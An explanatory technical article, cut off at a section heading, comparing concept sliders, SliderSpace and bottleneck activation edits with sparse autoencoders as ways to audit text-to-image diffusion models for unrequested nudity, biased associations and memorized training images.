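# Sparse autoencoders and prompt-defined directions in text-to-image diffusion models: which better surfaces unexpected content

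## How text-to-image diffusion models work, and what "unexpected content" means

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until an image remains. Much of the research on their inner workings uses Stable Diffusion, a model from 2022 whose weights anyone can download, or its larger successor SDXL. Stable Diffusion's training data came from more than two billion captioned images scraped from the web, too many for anyone to check, and the model can draw things that its makers did not intend and its users did not request. For example, a harmless prompt may return a nude or an almost unchanged photograph from the training set.

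An auditor looking for unexpected content can judge the finished pictures or examine the numbers the network computes while generating them. Two families of methods examine these numbers. One starts with a concept that a person names, such as nudity, and finds the direction in the numbers that corresponds to it. The other trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the numbers into thousands of recurring components, and a person then works out what each component means. Which family better surfaces content the auditor did not ask about depends on how the image model stores concepts and on how "unexpected" is defined.

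### From noise to image

Training begins with a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The constant $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so at large $t$ the image is almost entirely noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the value of $t$, and training adjusts its weights to minimise $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, the squared error of its noise prediction. Generation starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise, with each pass called a denoising step. Around 50 steps is common, though "distilled" versions such as SDXL Turbo need between one and four.

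Working on pixels at every step takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an autoencoder that compresses images into a smaller grid, called the latent, and then ran the whole diffusion process on latents. A decoder turns the final latent back into pixels. Stable Diffusion works this way.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that converts the words into a sequence of vectors, one per token (a word or piece of a word). According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Stable Diffusion's text encoder has about 123 million parameters and its denoising network about 860 million. The two meet in cross-attention layers:

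$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here the queries $Q$ come from the image positions, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text tokens. Each position compares its query with every token's key and receives a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on the tokens whose keys match best. One part of the picture can therefore draw mainly on "palm trees" and another on "dirt".

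Cross-attention alone tends to give images that follow the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the conditioning information from a random share of training examples, so that one network could predict noise both with a condition $c$ and with an empty one $\varnothing$. At each step the sampler computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

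$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

With $s=1$, guidance gives the ordinary conditional prediction; a larger $s$ improves quality but reduces variety. Guidance matters to anyone who studies the model's internals because each step produces two sets of activations, one with the prompt and one without. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that adding the same component to both passes in SDXL produced effects that worked against each other, so they had to add it to the prompted pass and subtract it from the unprompted one.

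### U-Nets and diffusion transformers

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.x, 2.x and SDXL is a U-Net, which shrinks the latent grid in stages to a bottleneck, then expands it back to its original size. Each position at the bottleneck represents a large patch of the picture, which is one reason researchers have looked there for directions that change whole attributes. The U-Net has cross-attention blocks at several resolutions, and SDXL Turbo has 11 such blocks. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) introduced a U-Net three times larger than those in earlier versions and added a second text encoder.

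Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, showed that diffusion models can work without the U-Net shape. Their diffusion transformer cuts the latent into square patches and treats each patch as a token, much as a language model treats a word. A 256×256 image gives a 32×32 latent, which 2×2 patches divide into 256 tokens. These pass through a stack of identical blocks, and the number of tokens stays the same throughout. Their models took class labels as input. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes how PixArt added cross-attention to text, and how a later design instead lets image and text tokens attend to one another jointly, with separate weights for each. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use the joint design.

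The newer models also have a different training target. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) describes rectified flow matching as a dominant formulation in recent systems, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. With this method, the network predicts the direction along a straight path between noise and image, whereas older models predict the noise.

These changes limit how far older findings apply to newer models. A diffusion transformer has no bottleneck, so methods that search the bottleneck have no obvious equivalent to search, and Flux has no separate cross-attention blocks like those Surkov and colleagues studied in SDXL Turbo. They did steer Flux Schnell, a four-step version of Flux, using components from one of its layers. That result is encouraging, but most of the detailed evidence still comes from U-Nets.

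### Activations, directions and superposition

Researchers in this area mostly use "activation" to mean the vector of numbers that one layer computes for one image position at one denoising step. In the SDXL Turbo blocks that Surkov and colleagues recorded, the positions form a 16×16 grid, and each has a vector of 1,280 numbers. Their 1.5 million prompts, run for one step each, produced 384 million vectors per block. They stored each block's update (its output minus its input), which isolates what that block contributes.

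The denoising step matters because the activations carry different information as generation proceeds. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) examined Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the beginning, middle and end of a 50-step run. Activations from the first step could be used to predict where objects in the final picture would lie, although the model's estimate of the image at that point showed nothing recognisable. Interventions at the start could move objects. By the middle the layout had settled and interventions changed only style, and at the end they changed only fine texture. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) recorded every tenth step of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that a linear prediction from the previous recorded step accounted for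 67% of the variance in later ones. Much of what an auditor would collect across steps is therefore repetition.

Both families of methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space of activations. In symbols, an activation $h$ is roughly a weighted sum

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $f_i$ measures how strongly the concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give a mechanical reason to expect this. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, and a unit in the next layer can pick out a concept in one operation if the concept lies along a fixed direction. Word embeddings supply the classic evidence: the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If the assumption holds, an auditor can measure a concept by projecting an activation onto its direction,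 and change the image by adding or subtracting that direction.

A layer with 1,280 dimensions can hold more than 1,280 concepts. Only 1,280 directions can be mutually perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it works because rare features seldom occur together and interfere with each other.

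*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition, in which two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so $h$ is positive when only the first feature is present and negative when only the second is. The code fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If $p$ is 1%, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers 99% of each feature's variance. A linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the features are.

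The example shows that a linear detector can score poorly on a concept that the layer does represent, so a low score is weak evidence that the concept is absent. It also shows that overlapping concepts affect one another's readings, which can cause false alarms during an audit. Superposition also explains why interpreting a layer one number at a time is usually hopeless, because a single number responds to several unrelated things. It is still an assumption that large image models store concepts as the toy networks do, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would generalise to real networks.

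Researchers who edit images through directions need to know whether the intended change happened and whether anything else changed. They can check the first with CLIP similarity. CLIP, described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), encodes images and texts as vectors, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well an image matches a description. For the second, they can use LPIPS, from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018). It measures the perceptual distance between two images by comparing the activations they produce in an image classifier, with weights calibrated on human judgments of similarity. A clean edit raises CLIP similarity to the requested description and keeps the LPIPS distance from the original small.

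### Known concepts, unknown concepts and three kinds of surprise

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between known and unknown concepts, a distinction that sorts these methods better than their architecture does. A known concept is an input to the method. The auditor specifies "nudity", for example, and asks whether it is present or how to remove it. An unknown concept is an output. The auditor asks what goes along with some outcome, and the method returns concepts the auditor did not specify. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue, mostly from work on language models, that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding unknown concepts. A familiar concept can still be "unknown" in this sense. In their example, everyone understands surprise, but a researcher may not have known beforehand that surprise predicts clicks on a headline.

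"Unexpected" is looser, and people apply it to at least three things that an auditor would have to look for in different ways.

The most studied kind of unexpected content is a familiar category of imagery that the prompt did not request. Hao and Srinivasan (2024), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, use the term "harm amplification" for harmful imagery that the prompt did not make explicit. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, had already measured something similar. They collected 4,703 real users' prompts by searching a public gallery of generated images for keywords related to hate, violence, sexual content and four other categories. An automatic filter rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced images that classifiers flagged as inappropriate between 34% and 52% of the time, depending on the category.

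Those rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the search favoured prompts whose images had already matched the keywords, and the classifiers also flag some innocent pictures (perhaps one in ten). The prompts are still a standard test. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports 646 detections of nude body parts in the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from them, and between 15 and 23 after recent safety methods are applied.

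With this kind of unexpected content, the auditor can already name the concept, such as nudity, but doesn't know which prompts will produce it. The word "nudity" is enough to define a direction. An ordinary image classifier can also check the finished picture for nudity, and any internal method has to outperform that classifier. A sparse autoencoder may well contain a nudity feature too, but finding it among thousands of features is extra work that a prompt-defined direction avoids.

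An association that nobody has listed is harder to catch. Schramowski and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with the name of a country or its people followed by "body", generating 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed explicit nudity, but for Japan the figure was over 75%. Safety lists routinely include nudity but not its link to one nationality, which the researchers tested for only because earlier work on the training data had pointed to it. They then tried to suppress inappropriate content in general by guiding the model away from a fixed list of words such as "violence" and "nudity". Japan's figure fell to 12%, close to the new average of about 9%, but the countries' rates before and after still correlated (0.52). Suppressing the general category had weakened the association without removing it, and the researchers noted that such biases must still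 be identified beforehand.

A method that takes concepts as inputs can find an association only if someone lists the right pair to test, and fifty countries and seven categories of harm already make 350 pairs. A sparse autoencoder needs no list, so it could in principle show someone an association they had never thought of. But it could also miss one. For example, if the dictionary has one feature for nudity and another for Japan, each looks unremarkable alone, and an association between the two appears only in how often they are active together. Rare content may get no feature at all.

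A near-copy of a training image can also be unexpected content, even when its subject, such as a film poster or a portrait of a private person, fits no category of harm. The problem is that the whole arrangement of the image closely matches one particular picture. A "poster" direction responds to copied and new posters alike, as does a feature that is active on thousands of posters. A sparse autoencoder might learn a feature for an image that recurs often enough in its training data, but its training objective does not guarantee this. An auditor who already has prompts that produce copies and prompts that do not can use them to define a direction for memorization. An auditor with the training set can compare images directly. Without it, the auditor has to rely on the model's behaviour, such as whether it produces the same picture from different starting noise.

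## Concept sliders: directions defined by pairs of prompts

An auditor who already has a concept in mind can define a direction for it by describing the concept and its opposite in words. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL in *Concept Sliders*. They used prompts such as "old person" and "young person" to train a small change to the model's weights that makes people in its images look older when added and younger when subtracted. Users can also choose how much of the change to apply, hence the name "slider". The method was intended for artists, but it is also relevant to auditors, particularly because of its side effects.

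### From three prompts to a direction

A slider for age starts with three prompts. The target prompt $c_t$ names what the slider should act on, here "person". The positive prompt $c_+$ is "old person" and the negative prompt $c_-$ is "young person". The aim is a new model $\theta^*$ that draws people much as the original model $\theta$ does, but with more weight on the images $X$ that look old:

$$P_{\theta^*}(X \mid c_t) \propto P_\theta(X \mid c_t)\left(\frac{P_\theta(c_+ \mid X)}{P_\theta(c_- \mid X)}\right)^{\eta}$$

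The fraction compares how well the two descriptions fit an image, and $\eta$ sets how strongly that comparison affects the image's probability. If "old person" fits a picture four times as well as "young person" does, $\eta = 1$ multiplies the picture's probability by four, relative to a picture that both descriptions fit equally, and $\eta = 2$ multiplies it by sixteen.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, but a diffusion model supplies their gradients. Bayes' rule rewrites $P(c_+ \mid X)$ as $P(X \mid c_+)P(c_+)/P(X)$, and $P(X)$ then cancels from the fraction. Taking the logarithm, and then the gradient with respect to the image, removes the remaining constants and leaves

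$$\nabla \log P_\theta(X \mid c_t) + \eta\,\big(\nabla \log P_\theta(X \mid c_+) - \nabla \log P_\theta(X \mid c_-)\big)$$

Each gradient points towards images that are more likely under one prompt. At a given noise level it is proportional to the noise the model predicts for that prompt, so the same formula works with noise predictions:

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c_t, t) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_t, t) + \eta\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_+, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_-, t)\big)$$

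This closely resembles classifier-free guidance, except that it subtracts the prediction for "young person" from the one for "old person", instead of subtracting the prediction for an empty prompt from the one for a full prompt. Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the model predicts noise of 0.30 for "person", 0.36 for "old person" and 0.28 for "young person". With $\eta = 2$, the new model should predict $0.30 + 2 \times (0.36 - 0.28) = 0.46$. Where the picture shows only a wall behind the person, the two age prompts should give nearly the same prediction, so the formula changes the result little.

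To build this behaviour into the model, Gandikota and colleagues trained a low-rank adaptor (LoRA), a standard way of modifying a large network cheaply. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,BA$$

If $W_0$ has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it holds about 1.6 million numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, and together they hold 10,240. (Rank 4 is the setting that *CASL* (2026) used when comparing sliders with a method based on sparse autoencoders.)

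Each training step partly denoises random noise with the prompt "person" and then computes the three predictions with the original model. The formula combines them into a target, and training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the modified model predicts that target from "person" alone. After training, the user no longer needs the age prompts. At generation, $\alpha = 0$ gives the original model, larger values make people older, and negative values make them younger. Changing $\alpha$ requires no retraining, whereas an earlier method for editing model weights required retraining with a larger $\eta$ for a stronger effect.

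Gandikota and colleagues also left the slider off for the first denoising steps. This helps because, as Tinaz and colleagues found, the layout settles early, so the person and the background are already in place when the slider starts to act. Starting later also weakens the edit.

### Side effects and preservation prompts

The prompts "old person" and "young person" mention only age, but the model's pictures for them may differ in other ways. If it draws men more often for "old person" than for "young person", the difference between the two predictions includes gender as well as age, and the slider learns both. When Gandikota and colleagues trained an age slider without correcting for this, it changed people's apparent race or gender in 36% of images.

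They corrected it with preservation prompts, which name attributes that should stay the same. If $\mathcal{P}$ is a list of races, the training target becomes

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_t, t) + \eta \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, (c_+, p), t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, (c_-, p), t)\big)$$

Each term now compares an old person with a young person of the same race, so race largely cancels out. The share of images with a changed race or gender fell to 10%. The edited images also stayed closer to the originals, with LPIPS distance falling from 0.17 to 0.06, and the ageing effect was no weaker.

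An artist would consider the 36% a defect, but an auditor can learn from it that the model may tie age to race or gender, although neither was in the prompts. A nudity slider might similarly reveal the link between nudity and Japan that Schramowski and colleagues measured, if it also changed people's apparent ethnicity. In this limited sense, sliders can surface unknown concepts even though the user has to start from known ones.

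Someone still has to notice a slider's unintended changes. Gandikota and colleagues counted changes of race and gender because they expected them, and their measure would miss it if a slider also made people look poorer or moved them into hospitals. An auditor could catch such changes by looking through the images, but images from an age slider won't reveal an association that has nothing to do with age.

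Training the slider can also cause side effects. With the same preservation prompts, race or gender changed in 19% of images without the low-rank constraint, compared with 10% with the constraint. Both versions used the same image model, so the model's associations can't explain the difference. An auditor who sees race change with age should therefore check whether the original model's pictures of "old person" and "young person" differ in the same way.

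Preservation prompts can hide associations in the model, because they correct the slider without changing the model. If a slider trained with them changes only age, that doesn't show that the model separates age from race. For an audit, it makes more sense to train the slider without preservation prompts first, then add them to see what they remove. Preservation prompts also require a list of attributes to protect, so the auditor still has to think of those attributes beforehand. Gandikota and colleagues suggested choosing this list automatically.

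Later users still had to guard against side effects. *VIBE* (2026), which describes an image editor, used SDXL sliders for traits such as surprise and age to make pairs of training images. It required the person's gender to stay the same in every pair and, for sliders other than age, apparent age to change by at most three years.

### Sliders from image pairs

Some differences are easy to see and hard to put into words, such as the exact shape of an eyebrow. For these, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the prompts with pairs of images, $x^A$ before the change and $x^B$ after it. They added noise $\epsilon$ to both and trained one adaptor to do two jobs:

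$$\big\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}_{-}(x_t^A)\big\|^2 + \big\|\epsilon - \hat{\epsilon}_{+}(x_t^B)\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat{\epsilon}_{-}$ is the model's noise prediction with the adaptor subtracted, and $\hat{\epsilon}_{+}$ is its prediction with the adaptor added. The adaptor must therefore help the model denoise the "before" image when subtracted and the "after" image when added. Anything the two images share doesn't require the adaptor to have different effects in the two cases, so it learns mainly what changed.

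The researchers tested this on pairs of faces with smaller and larger eyes. Two older methods, Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion, learn a concept from examples without a "before" picture. Trained on the large-eyed faces, they often added blonde hair or blue eyes, which were common in the examples. The slider enlarged the eyes more than either method and changed the rest of the picture much less (LPIPS of 0.06, against 0.23 and 0.21). The pairs can also come from another image generator. StyleGAN, an older type of network, has individual units that control details such as the distance between the eyes. The researchers varied one unit at a time to produce enough pairs to train a slider for the same detail in SDXL.

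Image pairs also have limits. Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*, used about 320 pairs of interiors to teach a version of Flux to switch lamps on and off. They trained a separate adaptor for each direction because one slider with two signs was not enough, since switching a lamp off means restoring details that its glare had hidden. Both adaptors did poorly on types of lamp missing from the training pairs, such as candle-style chandeliers and long fluorescent tubes.

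In an audit, image pairs would be most useful after another method has found a strange picture, because they need one as a starting point. An auditor can then pair that picture with a normal version, without having to describe what is strange about it, and test how readily the model produces the same oddity elsewhere.

### Quality and cost

Gandikota and colleagues compared their sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which adds a word such as "old" to the prompt and adjusts the cross-attention so the new picture keeps the original's structure. They generated 2,500 edited images per concept. A good edit has a high "CLIP change" (the increase in CLIP similarity to a description of the edit) and a low LPIPS.

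| Edit | CLIP change, slider | CLIP change, Prompt-to-Prompt | LPIPS, slider | LPIPS, Prompt-to-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3.93 | 1.10 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Hair | 5.59 | 3.45 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sky | 1.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Rust | 7.60 | 7.67 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The sliders disturbed the picture less in all four cases and made a stronger edit in three. When editing age, Prompt-to-Prompt also changed race or gender in 33% of images, compared with 10% for the slider.

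These results are for a single slider strength, which can mislead. Ezra, Zisling and colleagues (2025) showed in *FreeSliders* that a slider with a high CLIP change sometimes barely altered the picture over most of its range and then altered it abruptly. They preferred to measure how wide a range a slider covers, how evenly it moves through that range and how well it preserves everything else. They also found that the useful range differs between concepts, and that the strengths from −3 to 3 used in the original evaluation could miss it altogether. An auditor who tries one strength and sees nothing unusual may have chosen one that was too low.

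FreeSliders doesn't use an adaptor. The first few denoising steps use the target prompt alone, as in the original method. At each later step, FreeSliders runs the original model on the target, positive and negative prompts and combines the three predictions with the formula above. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating an image took 9.5 seconds instead of 6.5, but FreeSliders avoided the 22 minutes of training per concept that an ordinary slider required. Over ten concepts, it covered a slightly wider range than Concept Sliders (2.85 against 2.54 on the paper's CLIP-based measure) and preserved more of the picture (LPIPS of 0.018 against 0.062), with almost the same smoothness.

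The time saved matters when the list of concepts is long. Training sliders for the 350 combinations of country and harm would take about 128 hours at 22 minutes each, while FreeSliders could start on all of them immediately. FreeSliders also has no adaptor that could add side effects during training, so if race changes along with age, the cause must be the model's own predictions or the way the formula combines them. Finding the best range for each concept is still slow, because the automatic procedure that Ezra and colleagues propose generates 390 images per concept and takes 31 minutes, longer than training a slider.

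*Text Slider* (Chiu, Fang and Chen, 2025) reduces computation in a different way, by putting the adaptor in the text encoder. Training adjusts the encoding of "person" by the difference between the encodings of "old person" and "young person", again with preservation prompts, and never runs the image model. A slider for SDXL took 551 seconds to train, compared with 3,226 seconds for a Concept Slider on the same hardware. On SDXL it also produced larger CLIP changes for all four attributes tested, though it preserved the original picture somewhat less well for age and smiling. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its edit was stronger for smiling, but its CLIP change for curly hair was only 0.16, compared with 2.13 for a Concept Slider.

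Several image models share a text encoder, so the same Text Slider also works on Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux without retraining. But because the direction is the same for every model, it contains no information about how any of them represents age internally. An auditor using it can learn how the models differ only by comparing the images they generate.

*Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether a direction defined by words changes what the words describe. Chen, Wei and Yin tested several kinds of slider on properties that a computer can calculate from the finished image, such as brightness or whether the light falls from the left or the right. They scaled each property by how much it normally varies between images, then divided the average change in the requested property by the average of the largest unrequested change. A score below 1 means that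 the largest unrequested change was, on average, bigger than the requested one.

For lighting direction on SDXL, Concept Sliders scored 0.45, FreeSliders 0.50 and Text Slider 0.54, meaning their unwanted effects were about twice as large as the intended one. All three scored better on five simpler properties, including brightness and contrast, with averages of 0.76 for Concept Sliders, 1.50 for FreeSliders and 1.17 for Text Slider. Sliders that Chen and colleagues trained directly on the measurements scored 1.76 for lighting and averaged 2.59 for the simpler properties.

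A controlled test on Flux replaced the text-based target with a measured one and kept the adaptor, the training images and the number of training steps the same. The share of cases in which moving the slider steadily changed the lighting rose from 9.6% to 99.8%, so the weakness was in the text-based target, not the adaptor. Lighting is a hard test for text-based targets because few captions mention which side the light comes from, and directions for nudity or age may well be more accurate. The result also depends on the model and the method, since FreeSliders, which also starts from text, scored 2.99 for lighting on Flux. Still, an auditor can't assume that a slider called "violence" mainly changes violence, and measured sliders don't easily solve this because violence has no simple formula.

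Prompt pairs have at least been easy to carry over to newer models. *SIA* (2026) describes a method that builds a vector from paired positive and neutral prompts and adds it to the activations inside a diffusion transformer. *SliderEdit++* (2026) lists other methods that adjust the model's prediction at each step without any training. None of these methods needs a U-Net bottleneck, but someone still has to specify what to look for.

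### SliderSpace: many directions from one prompt

*SliderSpace* (Gandikota, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed part of that requirement. It takes a single prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and finds the main ways the model's pictures of monsters differ from one another, so nobody has to suggest "scaly" or "cute" beforehand.

The method begins by generating about 5,000 images from the same prompt with different starting noise. At each denoising step $t$ it estimates the final image by removing all the predicted noise at once:

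$$\tilde{x}_{0,t} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

CLIP converts each estimate into a vector $\phi(\tilde{x}_{0,t})$. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. This gives directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, where $n$ is typically between 32 and 64.

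These directions belong to CLIP, and the image model can't use them directly. SliderSpace therefore trains one low-rank adaptor for each. If $\Delta\phi_i$ is the change in an image's CLIP vector when adaptor $i$ is switched on, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - \cos(\Delta\phi_i, v_i)\big)$$

The loss reaches zero when every adaptor moves images exactly along its own direction. Since the directions are at right angles, two sliders should not end up doing the same thing. When Gandikota and colleagues trained several sliders on one concept without this objective, many were redundant or meaningless. The researchers named the directions only at the end, by showing the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet pairs of images with and without each slider and asking it what had changed.

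Most of the experiments used SDXL-DMD, a version of SDXL that needs only four steps but tends to produce very similar images for the same prompt. Finding 64 directions took under two hours on one A100 GPU, about a quarter of the time needed to train 64 Concept Sliders. To test whether the directions captured real variety, the researchers switched on three random sliders for each new image. The images became more varied and matched the prompt about as well as before. In side-by-side comparisons, people judged the SliderSpace images more diverse than SDXL-DMD's 72% of the time and more diverse than the full SDXL's 65% of the time. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because random edits usually make a set of images more varied. The test shows that the sliders make visible and sensible changes, but an auditor would also want to know how much the list of directions leaves out.

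An experiment on artistic styles comes closer to answering that. Enthusiasts had compiled a list of 4,388 artists whose style SDXL can imitate, working by trial and error. Gandikota and colleagues gave SliderSpace only the prompt "artwork in the style of a famous artist" and extracted 64 directions. They compared the images these produced with images made from the artists' names, using FID, which measures the statistical distance between two sets of images. SliderSpace came closer to the full range of artists than 64 Concept Sliders trained on prompts from a language model, and ten of its directions did as well as all 64 sliders. SliderSpace also beat a list of 4,388 style names that language models had suggested.

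This is good evidence that decomposing a model's own output can reveal more of its range than asking people or language models what to look for. But FID compares whole collections of images, so a close match doesn't mean every artist is represented, and a missing style may be the one an auditor needs to find. The researchers also note that their directions may not correspond to individual artists.

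Principal component analysis is likely to miss rare features. Suppose a feature appears in a fraction $p$ of the images and shifts their CLIP vectors by a distance $\delta$. It adds $p(1-p)\,\delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. A feature in half of the images adds $0.25\,\delta^2$, while a feature in one image out of a thousand adds about $0.001\,\delta^2$, roughly 1/250 as much. Among 5,000 images, the rare feature would appear about five times and would probably rank far below the 64 directions that SliderSpace keeps.

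A feature that appears in every image adds no variance, since $p(1-p)$ is zero when $p$ is 1. If a prompt returns the same copied photograph from every starting noise, SliderSpace has almost no variation to decompose. It is therefore best suited to content that appears in a substantial share of a prompt's images but not in all of them. The frequent nudity that Schramowski and colleagues found in images for Japan would fit, provided the auditor ran the method on that prompt. This is a prediction, since none of the SliderSpace experiments tested for unsafe content.

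The choice of CLIP also affects what the method can find. When Gandikota and colleagues applied the analysis to the image model's own estimates instead of CLIP vectors, the sliders mostly changed colours and shapes. With FaceNet, a face-recognition network, they obtained detailed facial attributes. They warn that an encoder may miss culturally specific content. A difference that CLIP doesn't capture can't become a direction. The labels are another source of error. Claude labelled one direction for "scientist" a "Black Lab Technician", although it was unclear from the pictures whether they showed a technician or a scientist. Such mistakes can spread because later researchers use the directions as ready-made categories. For example, *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) relies on SliderSpace for Flux because its method needs named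 axes.

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, tried to avoid using CLIP. They take two images the model drew from the same prompt, add noise to one, and calculate how the encoding of a word such as "monster" would have to change for the model to turn the noisy image into the other. They repeat this for 10,000 pairs and break down the resulting changes with either principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. The directions therefore reflect differences that the image model can produce in response to its prompt. With equal computing time, ELROND's images were more varied than SliderSpace's for four of the five concepts tested, and less varied for "car".

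Skierś and colleagues also argue that CLIP distorts the image model's own organisation. When they moved in equal steps between pairs of prompts, for example from "person" to "old person", the CLIP vectors of the resulting images followed a very crooked path. Much of that crookedness could come from small, meaningless differences between neighbouring pictures, because the average cosine between one step and the next was −0.47, and purely random jitter around a fixed point would give −0.5. ELROND's better results are stronger evidence against relying on CLIP.

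Finding more directions also makes interpretation more work. For each concept, ELROND's principal component analysis kept between 65 and 95 directions, while its sparse autoencoder had between 1,425 and 1,880 active features, some of which had no clear meaning. ELROND, like SliderSpace, also explores only the prompt it receives. Gandikota and colleagues once loosened this restriction by extracting 64 general directions from 8,000 varied captions, but mixing so many subjects makes anything peculiar to one of them even less likely to stand out. An auditor who runs either method on "a picture of a dog" will not learn what the model draws for "Japanese body", and needs a separate search to decide which prompts to examine.

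## Editing directions in the U-Net bottleneck

Concept sliders change a model's weights, while other methods leave the weights unchanged and look for directions in the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck. Some of these methods need a written description of the concept and others need no concept, so comparing them shows what an auditor gains and loses by specifying less.

### Adding a vector to the activations

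Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, proposed the bottleneck as a place to edit images. They gave the name "h-space" to its activations over all denoising steps. An edit adds a vector $v$ to the activation $h$:

$$h^{\text{edit}} = h + \gamma v$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit, and a negative $\gamma$ reverses it.

A simpler idea is to shift the model's noise prediction directly, but Kwon and colleagues found that this barely changes the picture. The formula for one denoising step shows why. Without added randomness, it is

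$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t$$

where $P_t = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon_\theta)/\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ is the current estimate of the finished image and $D_t = \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta$ puts back the noise that the next step expects. The predicted noise appears in both terms with opposite signs. Suppose that $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is 0.5 and the step removes a thousandth of the noise variance. Raising the predicted noise by 1 then takes 0.7075 from the first term and adds 0.7068 to the second, leaving a net change of only 0.0007.

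Their solution, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), uses the edited prediction in $P_t$ and the original one in $D_t$, so the edit no longer cancels out. This requires running the U-Net twice at every step. The asymmetry is helpful but not essential. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) added their vectors to both terms and got very similar edits after adjusting the strength.

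Kwon and colleagues reported that a vector has the same effect on different images, so one that makes one person smile also makes others smile. Doubling the vector widens the smile, and adding a second vector for youth also makes the person look younger. Subtracting the smile vector worked too, although training had never included negative strengths. Roughly the same vector works at every denoising step. Adding random noise as large as the smile vector to the bottleneck left the pictures realistic, whereas equivalent noise in the model's prediction badly distorted them.

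An auditor could therefore find a direction once and try it on many images. But a U-Net's skip connections carry information straight from its shrinking half to its expanding half, and *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) points out that some information never passes through the bottleneck. Haas and colleagues demonstrated this by swapping the bottleneck activations of two generated faces while keeping the starting noise the same. The images exchanged attributes such as gender but kept their backgrounds. Kwon and colleagues likewise found that their edits seldom affected the overall style or peripheral objects. Someone who monitors only the bottleneck could miss a disturbing object behind the main subject.

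### Directions from prompts, labels and missing words

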